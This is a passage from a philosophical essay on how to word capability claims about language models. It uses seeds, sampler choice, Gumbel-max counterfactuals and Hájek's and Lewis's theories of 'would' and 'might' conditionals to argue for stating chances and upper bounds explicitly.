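Research in 2026 has made repeatable runs easier to get. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-identical results when the chip type, software, number format and division of work between chips stayed the same. Changing the batch size could change a request's result, but changing the text of the other requests in the batch never did. *LLM-42* (2026) uses a fast method that may not be repeatable, checks the result and redoes the work where the check fails. It lists evaluation runs and safety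 audits as jobs that need exact repeatability. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch size constant, and describes another system, CoRun, that attaches the random generator to each request rather than to a position in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repeatability is a "tractable engineering problem".

Outputs that are repeatable on one machine may still differ on another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that outputs can differ between types of GPU even at temperature 0 with the same software version. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) discusses two implementations that each give perfectly repeatable outputs but differ from each other. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) studies the problem in image-generation models, for which its researchers knew of no tested fix.

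An evaluator who says "with seed 42 it would succeed" has to mean "with seed 42, on this kind of chip, with this software and this batch size". She can control all of these in her own lab, but a customer of a commercial service usually can't, so for him fixing the seed only partly specifies the conditions of the claim.

### "If someone ran it" names no seed

Most capability claims don't mention a seed. A developer who says that a model would add two numbers correctly means that it would do so for any user, and most users won't choose a seed. Success with seed 42 establishes only that the model would succeed with that seed, while the developer's claim also covers other seeds, such as 47.

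Hájek has an argument that applies here even if the world is completely deterministic. He imagines a thin glass with one tiny tough spot on its base. It would survive a strike there but break if struck anywhere else. He thinks "If someone struck the glass, it would break" is false because the strike might land on the tough spot. No chance is involved once the place of the strike is settled, but the sentence leaves that place open. Similarly, "if someone ran the toy model at temperature 1" leaves open which seed that person would use.

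He supports this with what he calls the poisoning principle. "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy" is false because of Baghdad, and adding Naples, Venice and Florence to the list doesn't make it true. More generally, "if D₁ or D₂ or … or Dₙ were the case, C would be the case" is false if any one of the separate conditionals is false. "If someone ran the toy model" amounts to "if someone ran it with seed 0, or seed 1, or …, or seed 99". The model would get the sum wrong with seed 47, so "if someone ran the toy model, it would get the sum right" is false, even though it would get the sum right with 90 of the seeds.

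This looks too strong as a general principle. Striking a match amounts to striking it in air or in a vacuum, so the principle makes "if someone struck it, it would light" false. Hájek may accept that result, but Lewis can reply, as before, that the vacuum worlds are too remote to count.

That reply doesn't work for seeds, since a world where the software picks 47 is no more remote than one where it picks 42. Treating numerically close seeds as close possibilities doesn't help either. Hájek objects to a similar idea about height, which implies that if a man were at least seven feet tall, he would be *exactly* seven feet tall, because that is closest to his actual height. The idea is even odder for seeds, since seed 46 gives a draw of 0.73 and a right answer while seed 47 gives a wrong one. So the argument about seeds needs only the weaker principle that an alternative as close as the others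 can't be ignored.

Sometimes the worlds where a run uses one particular seed are closer to the actual world than the rest. Suppose the evaluator makes all her runs with a script that sets the seed to 42. If she had made an eleventh run at noon, she would presumably have used the script, and the model would have given that seed's answer, 57. Lewis and Stalnaker can both call this counterfactual true, though Hájek would point out that she might have edited the script first.

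(A seed can also remove a possibility that the softmax formula leaves in. The tiny generator never supplies a number above 0.99. At temperature 0.1 the toy model answers 57 for any draw up to 0.9999999997, so every seed gives the right answer, even though the formula gives 47 a chance of 3 in 10 billion. Real generators are much finer, but they too have a limit.)

### Choosing a lucky seed

An evaluator who is allowed to choose the seed can pick one that makes a model look better than it is. For example, the tiny generator's first draw with seed 33 is 0.00. If the software assigns the lowest draws to "57", the toy model with its scores swapped would get the sum right with that seed, even though its chance of success is 0.1.

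Longer tests offer only limited protection against an evaluator who searches for a favorable seed. Suppose a model has an independent 0.5 chance of getting each of ten questions right, and the evaluator sets the seed once before asking all ten. The chance of a perfect score is 1 in 1,024. If she tries 10,000 seeds, about ten will give a perfect score. She can then truthfully report that the model would answer all ten questions correctly with one of those seeds, and the result will be repeatable.

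This can happen even if she is honest. If she tries 20 seeds and keeps the best, there is a 68 per cent chance that it scores at least eight out of ten.

This is awkward for Harding and Sharadin, whose definition requires only *some* set of background conditions, which includes the seed. Similarly, their evaluation procedure tests several sets of conditions and credits the model with the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under any one of them.

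Their "trying" condition doesn't rule out success from a lucky seed. A model might pick 57 or 47 with equal probability when asked for 23 + 34, and 58 or 48 when asked for 24 + 34. With the random draw fixed, its answer changes when 23 becomes 24. If rewording the question doesn't change the probabilities, it doesn't change the answer either. The model therefore passes both checks in their behavioural test and counts as trying to add, and under a lucky seed it succeeds every time it tries.

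The test does rule out models that guess blindly. UNIFORM ignores its input, so with a given seed it would give the same output whatever the question, and its output isn't directed at the sum. The model told to name a random number between 50 and 60 also fails. With fresh draws, it failed because its answer changed when someone reworded the question. Fixing the seed removes that problem, but its answer then also stays the same when the numbers in the sum change.

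The requirement that the model succeed reliably across queries helps more. Harding and Sharadin say that lucky guessing becomes a more remote explanation as the number of successes grows. That is true if the evaluator picks the seed in advance, but less true if she picks it after seeing the scores. If the model has a 0.5 chance of getting each of 100 questions right, the best of 10,000 seeds still has about a 60 per cent chance of scoring 69 or more. If the questions instead cover all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, the best of 10,000 seeds would get only about 52 per cent right, and even the best of all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible 64-bit seeds would get about 55 per cent.

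The definition can guard against lucky seeds for a broad skill like adding two-digit numbers, provided "across queries" means across nearly all of them. It gives much less protection for narrow capabilities and short benchmarks, which are common in practice. Choosing the conditions on one set of questions and testing them on another is an easy precaution, because a better prompt will usually help with the new questions too, while a lucky seed is no more likely to help with them than any other seed.

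In one situation, success that depends on a lucky seed does show an ability. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities that are specific to how people will use a model. Someone who has only memorised a set of vases can still detect forgeries for an auctioneer who never shows him any others. Likewise, if a company ships a product with a fixed seed and a fixed menu of ten questions, and the product gets all ten right, its customers will always get right answers. It would be fair to say that the product can answer those questions, but not that the model inside it has a general skill.

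### The same noise with a different prompt

An evaluator may want to know whether a model that failed with one prompt would have succeeded with another. The obvious test is to keep the seed, change the prompt and run the model again. This gives a definite result, but the result depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

Suppose each prompt has a success chance of 0.5. The table shows three possible samplers that differ only in which draws they assign to the right answer.

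| Sampler | Draws that succeed with prompt 1 | Draws that succeed with prompt 2 | Chance that prompt 2 would have succeeded, given that prompt 1 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 1 |
| B | Below 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 |
| C | Below 0.5 | 0.5 and above | 0 |

If each prompt were run a million times with fresh seeds, about half the runs would succeed in every case, so separate runs can't show which sampler the model uses. Sampler C can arise in practice from a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model gives options A and B equal probability, and the software assigns the low draws to "A". If the right answer is A in one version of the question and the evaluator swaps the options in the other, every draw that succeeds on the first version fails on the second.

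*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes a random outcome as a fixed function of its causes and some noise. It points out that listing the possible outcomes in a different order leaves their probabilities the same in any experiment, but can change what *would* have happened in a particular case.

If the first prompt succeeds with probability p and the second with probability q, the chance that the second would have succeeded, given that the first did, is at least (p + q − 1)/p (or zero, if that is negative) and at most q/p (or 1, if that is smaller). The table assumes p and q are equal.

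| Success chance of each prompt | Other prompt, after a success | Other prompt, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

If two prompts both have a high chance of success and one succeeds, the other would probably succeed with the same seed, whichever sampler is used. But evaluators are more likely to ask about the other prompt after the first has failed, and then the two chances of success don't determine whether the other would probably have succeeded with that seed.

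Some researchers deal with this by choosing a sampler that seems to give sensible counterfactuals. The usual choice is Gumbel-max sampling. The software gives every token i in the vocabulary its own noise, gᵢ = −ln(−ln rᵢ), where rᵢ is a fresh draw between 0 and 1, and then picks the token with the highest value of

uᵢ / t + gᵢ

where uᵢ is the token's score and t is the temperature, as before. The results have exactly the softmax probabilities. In the toy model at temperature 1, "57" wins unless the noise for "47" exceeds its own by more than ln 9. The difference between two such noises is above x with probability 1/(1 + eˣ), which for x = ln 9 is 1/10.

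The method separates the noise from everything else, so an evaluator can record the noise, change something else and replay the same noise. The table shows the toy model's answers at three temperatures for two values of the noise for "47", with the noise for "57" fixed at −0.19.

| Noise for "47" | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 47 | 47 | 57 |
| 1.50 | 47 | 57 | 57 |

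In the first row the model fails at temperature 1, and the replay implies that it would have succeeded at 0.5.

Oberst and Sontag favour Gumbel-max sampling because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. If a change doesn't lower the odds of the actual outcome relative to some alternative, the counterfactual outcome can't be that alternative. A sampler that uses a single random draw between 0 and 1 can violate this. Suppose it gives "47" for draws below 0.3, "57" for draws from 0.3 to 0.7, and an irrelevant word for higher draws. A draw of 0.68 gives "57". A better prompt then changes the three probabilities from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35, so "57" now covers draws from 0.1 to 0.65. The right answer, "57", has become more likely relative to both alternatives, but the same draw now gives the irrelevant word. Under Gumbel-max sampling, the answer would still have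 been "57".

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) applies the method to text by reusing each token's noise after an intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2024) also infers noise that could have produced an existing text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to generate altered versions of students' writing. Recovering noise adds another uncertainty, because many different noise values would have produced the same text.

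Gumbel-max sampling isn't the only method with the stability property. Lorberbom and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, propose a family of alternatives and suggest choosing whichever gives the least variable estimates of a treatment's effect. Low variance is a sensible criterion for a statistician, but it isn't evidence about what would have happened. Ravfogel and colleagues note that Gumbel-max is the only choice if separate noise is added to each option's score and the option with the highest total wins. But software that uses one random draw per token doesn't meet that assumption.

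Gumbel-max sampling doesn't solve the problem in the multiple-choice example either. The noise is attached to the tokens "A" and "B", and swapping the options doesn't change either token's probability. With the same seed, the model would therefore have picked "A" both times, succeeding on one version and failing on the other. If the evaluator knows which sampler her software uses, there is a right answer about what that software would have done with the same seed. But another lab with the same weights, prompts and seed, and a different sampler, can truthfully report the opposite, so the answer is weak evidence about which prompt is better.

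### Morgenbesser's coin

Most people also hold the noise fixed while changing something else when they reason about a famous example named after the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. In the version in Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin*, a machine decides a fair coin toss by firing a photon at two slits, so the outcome is truly random. Lucky could bet on heads but bets on tails. Susan presses the machine's button, and the coin lands heads. Most people agree that if Lucky had bet on heads, he would have won.

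The usual justification for holding the coin's result fixed is that his bet had no effect on it. Many philosophers have therefore added a rule to Lewis's theory, which Loewenstein calls the causal independence thesis. It says that to find the closest worlds, we should hold fixed the relevant facts that don't causally depend on the "if" part, such as how the coin landed, and let the others vary, such as who won. The example also explains why Lewis gave approximate similarity "little or no" weight instead of none. Hájek's Doomsday machine gives Lewis a reason to assign it no weight, but Morgenbesser's coin seemed to him to require a little.

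Loewenstein doubts that Lucky would have won. In a deterministic world, a different bet would not change the coin's path, so the coin would still land heads. But if the toss is random, a world where Lucky bets on heads is a different world from the start, and the photon could go either way. Our confidence that Lucky would have won may come from everyday events, which are so nearly determined that we rarely notice randomness.

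Loewenstein adds a second case, in which Lucky presses the button instead of Susan. Few people would say that the coin would still have landed heads. But the causal independence thesis seems to imply that it would have, since who presses the button makes no difference to whether the coin lands heads rather than tails. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett avoids this result by asking whether the outcome lies on a causal chain that runs through the change. Lucky's bet isn't on the chain from the button to the coin, but his pressing the button would start a new chain. Loewenstein finds this ad hoc, because no chain of causes settles which slit the photon enters. But people do treat the bet and the button press differently, and Bennett's rule seems to describe the difference well.

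Fixing the seed makes a model deterministic, which removes the dispute about both examples. Suppose a colleague declines to bet that the toy model will answer 57, and an evaluator then runs it with seed 42 and gets 57. If the colleague had bet, he would have won, and Loewenstein could agree. If he had run the model himself with the same seed on the same machine, it would also have answered 57. With a fresh seed, his run would be like Lucky pressing the button.

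Changing the prompt is a harder case, because the prompt affects the answer. It doesn't affect the noise, so under the causal independence thesis we should hold the noise fixed and let the answer vary, as the replay method does. But the thesis doesn't define the noise. If the sampler makes a single draw for each generated token, the noise at each step is one number. In Gumbel-max sampling, it is a separate number for every token in the vocabulary. The two methods can give opposite results for the same pair of prompts, so if an evaluator reports only the weights, the prompts and the temperature, readers can't work out whether the other prompt would have succeeded.

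## What "might succeed" says about a model

A claim about a seeded run is useful only to readers who know the sampler, the software and the hardware. An evaluator who would rather not choose a seed can replace "would" with "might" and write "if someone ran the toy model, it might answer 57". Hájek accepts sentences like this. He takes "if Kennedy had survived Dallas, he might have served his full term" to mean that there would have been at least some chance of his doing so. On this reading, a might-counterfactual is the vaguest possible claim about chance. The toy model's chance of answering 57 is 0.9, so the sentence is true, but so is the same sentence about any other answer the model has some chance of giving.

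("Might" and "some chance" come apart when there are infinitely many trials. A coin that someone tossed forever might land tails every time, although the chance of this is zero. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has only finitely many possible outputs, so evaluators can ignore the exception.)

### Nearly every model might do nearly anything

A model might succeed even if it has almost no chance of doing so. Take UNIFORM, the imaginary system that draws every token with equal probability. Suppose its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the only correct answer to a question is 20 tokens long. The chance that UNIFORM gives this answer is (1/100,000)²⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A billion computers each making a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10³⁵ attempts by now, and the chance that even one had succeeded would be about 4 in 10⁶⁵. Still, if someone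 ran UNIFORM, it might give the correct answer.

In a real language model, the softmax formula gives every token some probability at any positive temperature, so without truncation the model might produce any text that its vocabulary can spell and its length limit allows. "It might succeed" is then false only if no permitted output would count as success, as when the task is to prove a false statement or to write a novel in 100 tokens. Readers therefore learn something about the task from this claim, but almost nothing about the model.

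Harding and Sharadin require reliable success for ability, so they credit UNIFORM with hardly any abilities. Even a long run of correct answers would be luck. They admit that a system "can", in one sense, do whatever it has just done, but they think this "circumstantial" reading misleads people about ability. A lottery player can win in this sense without having any talent for winning. "Might succeed" expresses roughly the circumstantial reading, so it can't replace "would succeed" in a claim about skill.

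Their formal definition doesn't quite give this result on its own. UNIFORM never counts as trying, so "if it tries, it succeeds" is trivially true of it. The definition needs an extra requirement, such as the one they mention for the model that never attempts hate speech, that a successful action be practically available. If an evaluator measures availability as they suggest, by the total probability of the outputs that would count as success, UNIFORM's correct answer scores 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

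### How truncation can make "might" false

Truncation gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, so it can make "might succeed" false. The toy model with its scores swapped answers "57" with a chance of 0.1 at temperature 1. With a nucleus threshold of 0.95, the software keeps both answers, and the model might get the sum right. With the same weights and a threshold of 0.85, the software keeps only "47", and the model could not get the sum right however often someone ran it.

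The same thing can happen in the middle of a long answer. Suppose every correct proof of a theorem needs an unusual word at a certain point, where the common continuations have a total probability of 0.992, the token for the unusual word has 0.005, and all other tokens share 0.003. A nucleus threshold of 0.999 keeps the unusual word, because the more likely tokens don't reach 0.999 without it. A threshold of 0.99 discards it, which rules out every correct proof. Anthropic changed its default by this much in 2025, which could have made some "might" claims false without any change to the weights. Most tasks have many correct outputs, though, and truncation makes "might succeed" false only if it removes all of them, which is hard to check.

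If the evaluator applied the same threshold of 0.99 to UNIFORM, the software would keep 99,000 of the 100,000 tokens. Because all the tokens are equally likely, it would have to drop the other 1,000 by some arbitrary rule, such as their position in the vocabulary. About 18 per cent of answers made of 20 different tokens would become impossible.

The random number generator can rule out far more texts. If each run starts from a 64-bit seed, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible runs, but there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token texts. Nearly all of these texts, almost certainly including the correct answer, would not appear under any seed. So "UNIFORM might answer correctly" is true of the formula but probably false of any actual program.

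Harding and Sharadin don't count the sampling method as part of the model, so on their convention "this model might succeed" is incomplete until the evaluator names a setup. She could instead say that the model might succeed in *some* setup, but that would again be true of nearly every model, because sampling without truncation is one such setup.

### Other readings of "might"

Perhaps the chance reading of "might" is too weak. On Lewis's reading, "it might succeed" means that it is false that the model would fail. If Hájek is right that "it would fail" is false whenever success has any chance, the two readings agree about UNIFORM. But if a correct answer from UNIFORM would be a quasi-miracle, it is true that UNIFORM would fail, and therefore false that it might succeed. The swapped toy model, with its chance of 0.1, might still succeed. This result is much more useful because it distinguishes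 an unreliable model from a hopeless one.

However, it is hard to say that something has a chance of happening and deny that it might happen. Eagle (2007), in *‘Might’ Counterfactuals*, describes Lewis's response, which was that "might" is ambiguous and can also mean "if someone ran it, success would be possible". In this second sense UNIFORM might succeed, even though it would fail. Eagle finds this somewhat ad hoc, because Lewis doesn't say when speakers use which sense. He also points out that if the second sense were readily available, people should sometimes accept "it would fail, but it might succeed", and they hardly ever do. He considers neither objection decisive.

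Eagle also argues against duality with a biased coin, and the toy model works as well:

1. It is likely that if someone ran the toy model, it would answer 57.
2. By duality, "it might answer 47" means that it is false that it would not answer 47. The toy model has only two answers, so this amounts to denying that it would answer 57.
3. So it is unlikely that the model might answer 47.

But it seems obvious that the model might answer 47. A defender of duality can reply that "likely" belongs inside the conditional, so that step 1 really means "if someone ran it, it would be likely to answer 57". Eagle thinks this distorts what people say. Suppose someone has already tossed the coin, and I haven't seen the result. I can sensibly say it is likely that if I had bet on heads, I would have won, although the chance of heads is by now either 0 or 1. Hájek can simply reject step 1, since he thinks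 "it would answer 57" is certainly false. (In a note added in 2010, Eagle says that he no longer accepts his paper's conclusion, and that its arguments no longer convince him.)

Duality also fits badly with conditional excluded middle, the principle that the model either would succeed or would fail. If it is false that the model would fail, the principle implies that it would succeed, so duality would make "might succeed" and "would succeed" mean the same thing. People who accept the principle therefore need another account of "might". In *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle*, Williams recommends combining a theory of counterfactuals with a separate theory of epistemic modals, words such as "perhaps" that express what somebody's knowledge leaves open.

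DeRose reads "it might succeed" as "for all I know, it would," and Stalnaker defends this reading too. Suppose an evaluator has never tested a model on Welsh poetry, and a colleague has watched it fail 10,000 times. She can truly say that it might write a good Welsh poem, because her claim is about how little she has tested. He perhaps can't, though they are talking about the same model in the same setup.

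Lewis objected to readings like this one with the example "If I had looked in my pocket, I might have found a penny", which DeRose (1994) also uses in *Lewis on ‘Might’ and ‘Would’ Counterfactual Conditionals*. If there was no penny in the pocket, the sentence seems false, even if the speaker didn't know that. Likewise, if the software has discarded the only correct token, "it might succeed" seems false even if the evaluator hasn't read the settings. DeRose's version avoids this problem because, as Eagle reports it, something is epistemically possible only if nobody in the relevant community knows that it is false and they have no relevant way to find out. The evaluator could look up the nucleus threshold, so she can't truly say that the model might succeed. But it is unclear how much investigation counts as relevant. If 10,000 test runs count, she may be wrong about the Welsh poem too.

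Stefánsson objects that a physical chance doesn't depend on what anyone knows. On his view, "it might succeed" can mean that the ordinary facts don't rule success out. He compares such claims with a prediction about lunch. When he eats in an hour, his plate might fly off sideways, because physics allows it, but it probably won't. Similarly, UNIFORM might succeed, but it almost certainly wouldn't.

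His account also covers cases without chance, when the "if" part leaves something open. Suppose a model runs at temperature 0 and answers correctly only when the prompt asks for intermediate steps. If nothing settles which prompt someone would have used, the model might have succeeded, even though the prompt determines its answer.

The table shows what the four readings imply for three setups. The second column assumes Lewis's theory of quasi-miracles. The third assumes that the evaluator knows the setup and that a person can know that a nearly certain "would" claim is true.

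| Setup | Some chance of success | False that it would fail | For all she knows, it would succeed | Ordinary facts don't settle that it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, scores swapped, temperature 1 | True | True | True | True |
| The same, with only "47" kept | False | False | False | False |
| UNIFORM, one 20-token answer | True | False | False, in ordinary conversation | True |

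None of the readings distinguishes a success chance of 0.1 from one of 0.9. If an evaluator has seen the original toy model succeed in 900 of 1,000 runs and writes "it might succeed", her claim is true, but her readers will probably think the model is much worse than it is, because people usually say "might" when they can't say anything stronger.

### A non-negligible chance

A natural repair is to say that if someone ran the model, it would have a non-negligible chance of success. This claim is false of UNIFORM and true of the swapped toy model, and it doesn't depend on quasi-miracles or on what the evaluator knows. In Hájek's terms, it is slightly stronger than "at least some chance", on a scale that continues through "fairly likely" to "very probably".

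The step changes the logic, however. On the chance reading, a model might prove a theorem only if there is some particular wording of the proof that it might produce. This need not hold if "might" means "has a non-negligible chance". Suppose a proof has a million possible wordings, the model has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing each, and anything below 1 in 1,000 counts as negligible. The model then has a 0.1 chance of proving the theorem, which is not negligible, but a negligible chance of producing any particular wording.

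This mirrors the failure of agglomeration for "would" with a threshold below 1. It suggests that the repaired sentence is a probabilistic conditional with an unstated threshold, and no longer a "might" claim. The evaluator will have to state that threshold, because a chance that is negligible for one user may not be negligible for a service with millions of users.

### Reasons to keep "might"

A single success proves a "might" claim. If a model has solved a problem once, it might have solved it in that setup, and the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the chance of success or have a theory of closeness. This makes "might" claims useful for reporting that something not seen before is possible.

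An observed success is usually more informative than the claim that a model "might succeed." "It might succeed" is compatible with a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. "It succeeded once in 1,000 runs" practically rules out a chance that small, since even with a chance of one in a billion per run, a success in 1,000 runs would happen only about one time in a million. Evaluators who observe a success should report it along with the number of attempts.

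"Might" also suits warnings. "It might fail" is true of the toy model at temperature 1, and someone about to rely on a single answer needs to know that. Harding and Sharadin say the circumstantial reading may matter when people decide where to deploy a model. They are mainly concerned with skill, but whether the model showed any won't matter to a person harmed by its output.

### Saying that a model could not do something

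Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities often want to show that a model lacks them. Harding and Sharadin allow that a single success may matter for outputs such as hate speech. Their rule against counting coincidences also matters less for such outputs, because an abusive message is harmful even if the model produced it by accident.

The claim that a model could not produce the harmful output would reassure everyone, but taken literally it is false of every model that samples from its full vocabulary at a positive temperature, for the same reason that "might succeed" is true of them. It is false even of a tiny model trained on nursery rhymes and of UNIFORM, which has some chance of typing out any dangerous instructions that anyone could write. A regulator therefore can't use the claim to decide which of these models to worry about.

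Truncating the vocabulary or setting the temperature to 0 can make the claim true for one prompt, but not for every prompt. A model at temperature 0 may refuse a request every time and then comply when the user rewords it or uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its refusal training. A user can even paste in the harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, so the evaluator's definition of success has to exclude copying.

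Showing that a model has an ability also takes less evidence than showing that it lacks one. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that *some* set of conditions works, so one good prompt is enough to establish an ability. Inability means that no set works, and an evaluator can't establish that by testing several, because the next prompt may succeed. Running the same prompt more times can't show that the chance is zero either. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer on each run, 1,000 runs would still produce no harmful answers about 37 per cent of the time.

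A defensible replacement puts an upper limit on the chance and says what the limit covers. For example:

*If someone without access to the weights sent this system any one request of the kinds we tested, the chance of a usable harmful answer would be below one in a million.*

The sentence names the system, the kinds of request, the test for harm and the limit. It is true of UNIFORM for any long harmful text, and false of a model that complies once in 1,000 requests. "Of the kinds we tested" makes the claim much weaker than "could not", but evidence can support it, and a new jailbreak outside those kinds doesn't refute it. Readers can also see which attacks the evaluator left out.

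For ordinary skills, the evaluator can compare the model with a blind guesser. Any guesser might get a four-option question right, so "it could not answer correctly" is false even of a model that only guesses. She can instead test the claim that "it would have no more than a 0.25 chance of answering correctly."

The reference to the weights matters because safeguards often lie outside them. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output before the user sees it, though they acknowledge that real filters aren't perfect. They conclude that the model has the ability on its own but not when combined with the filter. So a claim that is true of a company's chat service may be false of the same weights run without the filter.

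A limit on what a model can write doesn't limit what people can do with its help. Harding and Sharadin note that even if a model can't create malware, inexperienced programmers may be able to create it by using the model. An evaluator worried about this has to test what those programmers produce, because the finished program may not appear in any single answer from the model.

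## Stating the chance of success inside the conditional

In the example about harmful answers, "below one in a million" is a limit on a chance. An evaluator can word claims about ordinary skills in the same way. Instead of saying that the toy model would answer 57, she can write:

*If someone ran the toy model on 23 + 34 at temperature 1, it would have a 0.9 chance of answering 57.*

This is a probabilistic conditional, a counterfactual with a chance in its "then" part. Because it contains "would", its truth still depends on the closest worlds where someone runs the model. Those worlds differ in the number drawn, and so in the answer, but they have the same scores and temperature. The chance of 57 is therefore 0.9 in all of them, so the sentence is true on Lewis's theory without appeal to quasi-miracles, and on Stalnaker's theory whichever closest world the selection function picks.

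Hájek can accept it too, since he suspects that such sentences are true when the laws of nature connect the "if" part to the chance. Tossing a coin doesn't guarantee heads, but it may determine the chance of heads. People still have to estimate that chance from the coin's shape and its past tosses, whereas anyone who has a language model's weights, prompt and settings can calculate the chance of each next token.

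The 16 runs that led to a contradiction for "would succeed" don't lead to one here. Each run would have a 0.9 chance of success, so by agglomeration all 16 would each have a 0.9 chance. It doesn't follow that all 16 would succeed. The chance of that is only about 0.185, which the evaluator can truly state in a second conditional.

The new wording is also consistent with "it might answer 47". Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, notes that "would very probably" tends to suggest "might not". He imagines a doctor who tells your father that he would survive if he took a pill. Your father takes it and dies. You would have a much weaker case against the doctor if the doctor had said "you would very probably survive".

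That protection makes the claim harder to test. One wrong answer would refute the claim that a run will succeed, but evidence can only make a claimed 0.9 chance of success more or less believable.

### The probability that it would succeed

The sentence "the probability that the toy model would answer 57 if someone ran it is 0.9" looks almost the same, but its probability applies to the whole conditional and usually expresses somebody's confidence.

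An evaluator's confidence that a model would have given an answer can differ from the chance the model would have had of giving it. The evaluator who lost her notes thought the temperature at noon was equally likely to have been 1 or 2, so her confidence that the model would have answered 57 was 0.825. But she knows that "it would have had a 0.825 chance of answering 57" is false, because the chance was either 0.9 or 0.75.

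*Chances, Credences and Counterfactuals* gives an example with a coin that is equally likely to be fair, two-headed or two-tailed. The expected chance of heads is (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3, or one half. Someone who knows that her coin is fair also gives heads a probability of one half. If the first toss lands heads, she should still say one half, but someone with the unknown coin should now say five sixths. A reader told only that a model has "a 50 per cent probability of succeeding" can't tell whether the evaluator knows that the chance is 50 per cent or is averaging over several possible chances.

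Both calculations use Skyrms' Thesis, which ties confidence in a counterfactual to expected chance. Bradley's *Probabilities of Counterfactuals* defends a variant that replaces the chance with the confidence of an ideal expert, who reasons faultlessly and is always as well informed as anyone could be at the time.

Edgington (2008) would describe the evaluator's 0.825 differently. On her suppositional view, someone who says "if I had run it, it would have answered 57" supposes that the run took place and makes a statement under that supposition. The conditional itself can't be true or false. The speaker's confidence is how likely she thinks a 57 was, given a run, just before noon, when the run could still have happened.

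Edgington gives the example of a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and who says that she would be halfway to Paris by now if she had caught the plane. The mechanic has heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and tells her so. Her earlier chance of arriving was high, but she would be dead. Edgington therefore also takes account of later events that don't depend causally on the "if" part. Similarly, if the provider's servers all failed one second after noon, the eleventh run would probably have produced nothing.

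Hájek points out a difficulty with this adjustment. Suppose the plane crashed because it was overloaded. An extra passenger would have made it heavier, so the crash wasn't wholly independent of her catching it, yet we still want to say it would have crashed if she had. A server that failed under too many requests raises the same difficulty. An evaluator can avoid it by saying whether her stated chance of success takes outages into account.

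Hájek's main objection is to assigning probabilities to sentences that have no truth values. Probabilities normally guide bets, but nobody could win a bet on a sentence that is neither true nor false. A conditional bet, which is called off if the run doesn't happen, is worthless to someone who knows that the run didn't happen, however confident she is in the counterfactual. Nobody can check her calibration either, because that means checking whether about 90 per cent of the claims she gave a probability of 0.9 are true. Edgington can answer that the probabilities belong to a hypothetical earlier self, for whom the run was still possible. Hájek isn't convinced that this is enough, but he doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

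If we drop the reference to anyone's view, we are left with the conditional chance itself, which is objective. On Leitgeb's account, "it would succeed" is true when that chance is very high. Hájek had for years called such sentences approximately true, but in 2014 he explained why he had stopped. The speed of light is approximately 3 × 10⁸ metres per second because the exact speed is close to that number. A world where a coin has a 0.99 chance of heads needn't be close to a world where it lands heads, since it may land tails. Likewise, a run that fails despite a 0.99 chance of success isn't an approximate success.

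A probabilistic conditional can be true or false, so Hájek's objection to Edgington doesn't apply to it. It also states the chance itself, so nobody has to treat a high chance as near-truth.

### The triviality results

Several proofs show that Skyrms' Thesis can't hold without restriction, though it seems obviously right. They are called triviality results because they show that the thesis holds only in trivial cases. The first ones concerned ordinary "if" sentences such as "if the card is red, it is a diamond". In 1976 Lewis showed that the probability of such a sentence can't always equal the probability of its "then" part given its "if" part.

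Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, gives a short proof for counterfactuals. Applied to the evaluator without her notes, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose she became certain that the model would have answered 57. By Skyrms' Thesis, the expected chance would then have to be 1. An average of chances is 1 only if every chance she takes seriously is 1, so she would have to be certain that the chance had been exactly 1.
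2. If she became certain that the model would not have answered 57, she would have to be certain that the chance had been 0.
3. So, before she learns either of these things, her confidence that the chance was exactly 1 must equal her confidence in the counterfactual, which is 0.825.
4. But she knows that the chance was 0.9 or 0.75.

The third step assumes that a rational person remains rational after learning something and updating in the standard way, so the thesis still applies to her. This is a problem because, under the thesis, learning how a run would have gone amounts to learning that it had to go that way.

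Williams (2012) had reached a similar result in *Counterfactual Triviality*, with an argument closer to Lewis's. In Schultheis's retelling, the argument adds Lewis's Principal Principle, which says roughly that someone who knows the chance of an event should be that confident in it. The chance of the counterfactual then has to equal the conditional chance, and by Lewis's reasoning it may also have to equal the plain chance of the "then" part. Suppose the evaluator had a 0.1 chance of making the noon run. The chance of a 57 given the run is 0.9, but the plain chance of a 57 at noon is only 0.09. The two can be equal only if making the run doesn't affect whether a 57 appears.

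Wu (2022) disputes this argument in *Counterfactual Triviality and Structural Causal Models*, on the grounds that two of Williams's four premises are about different types of counterfactual and so can't be combined. Schwarz (2016) reviews the triviality arguments of the time in *Subjunctive conditional probability* and finds them unsuccessful.

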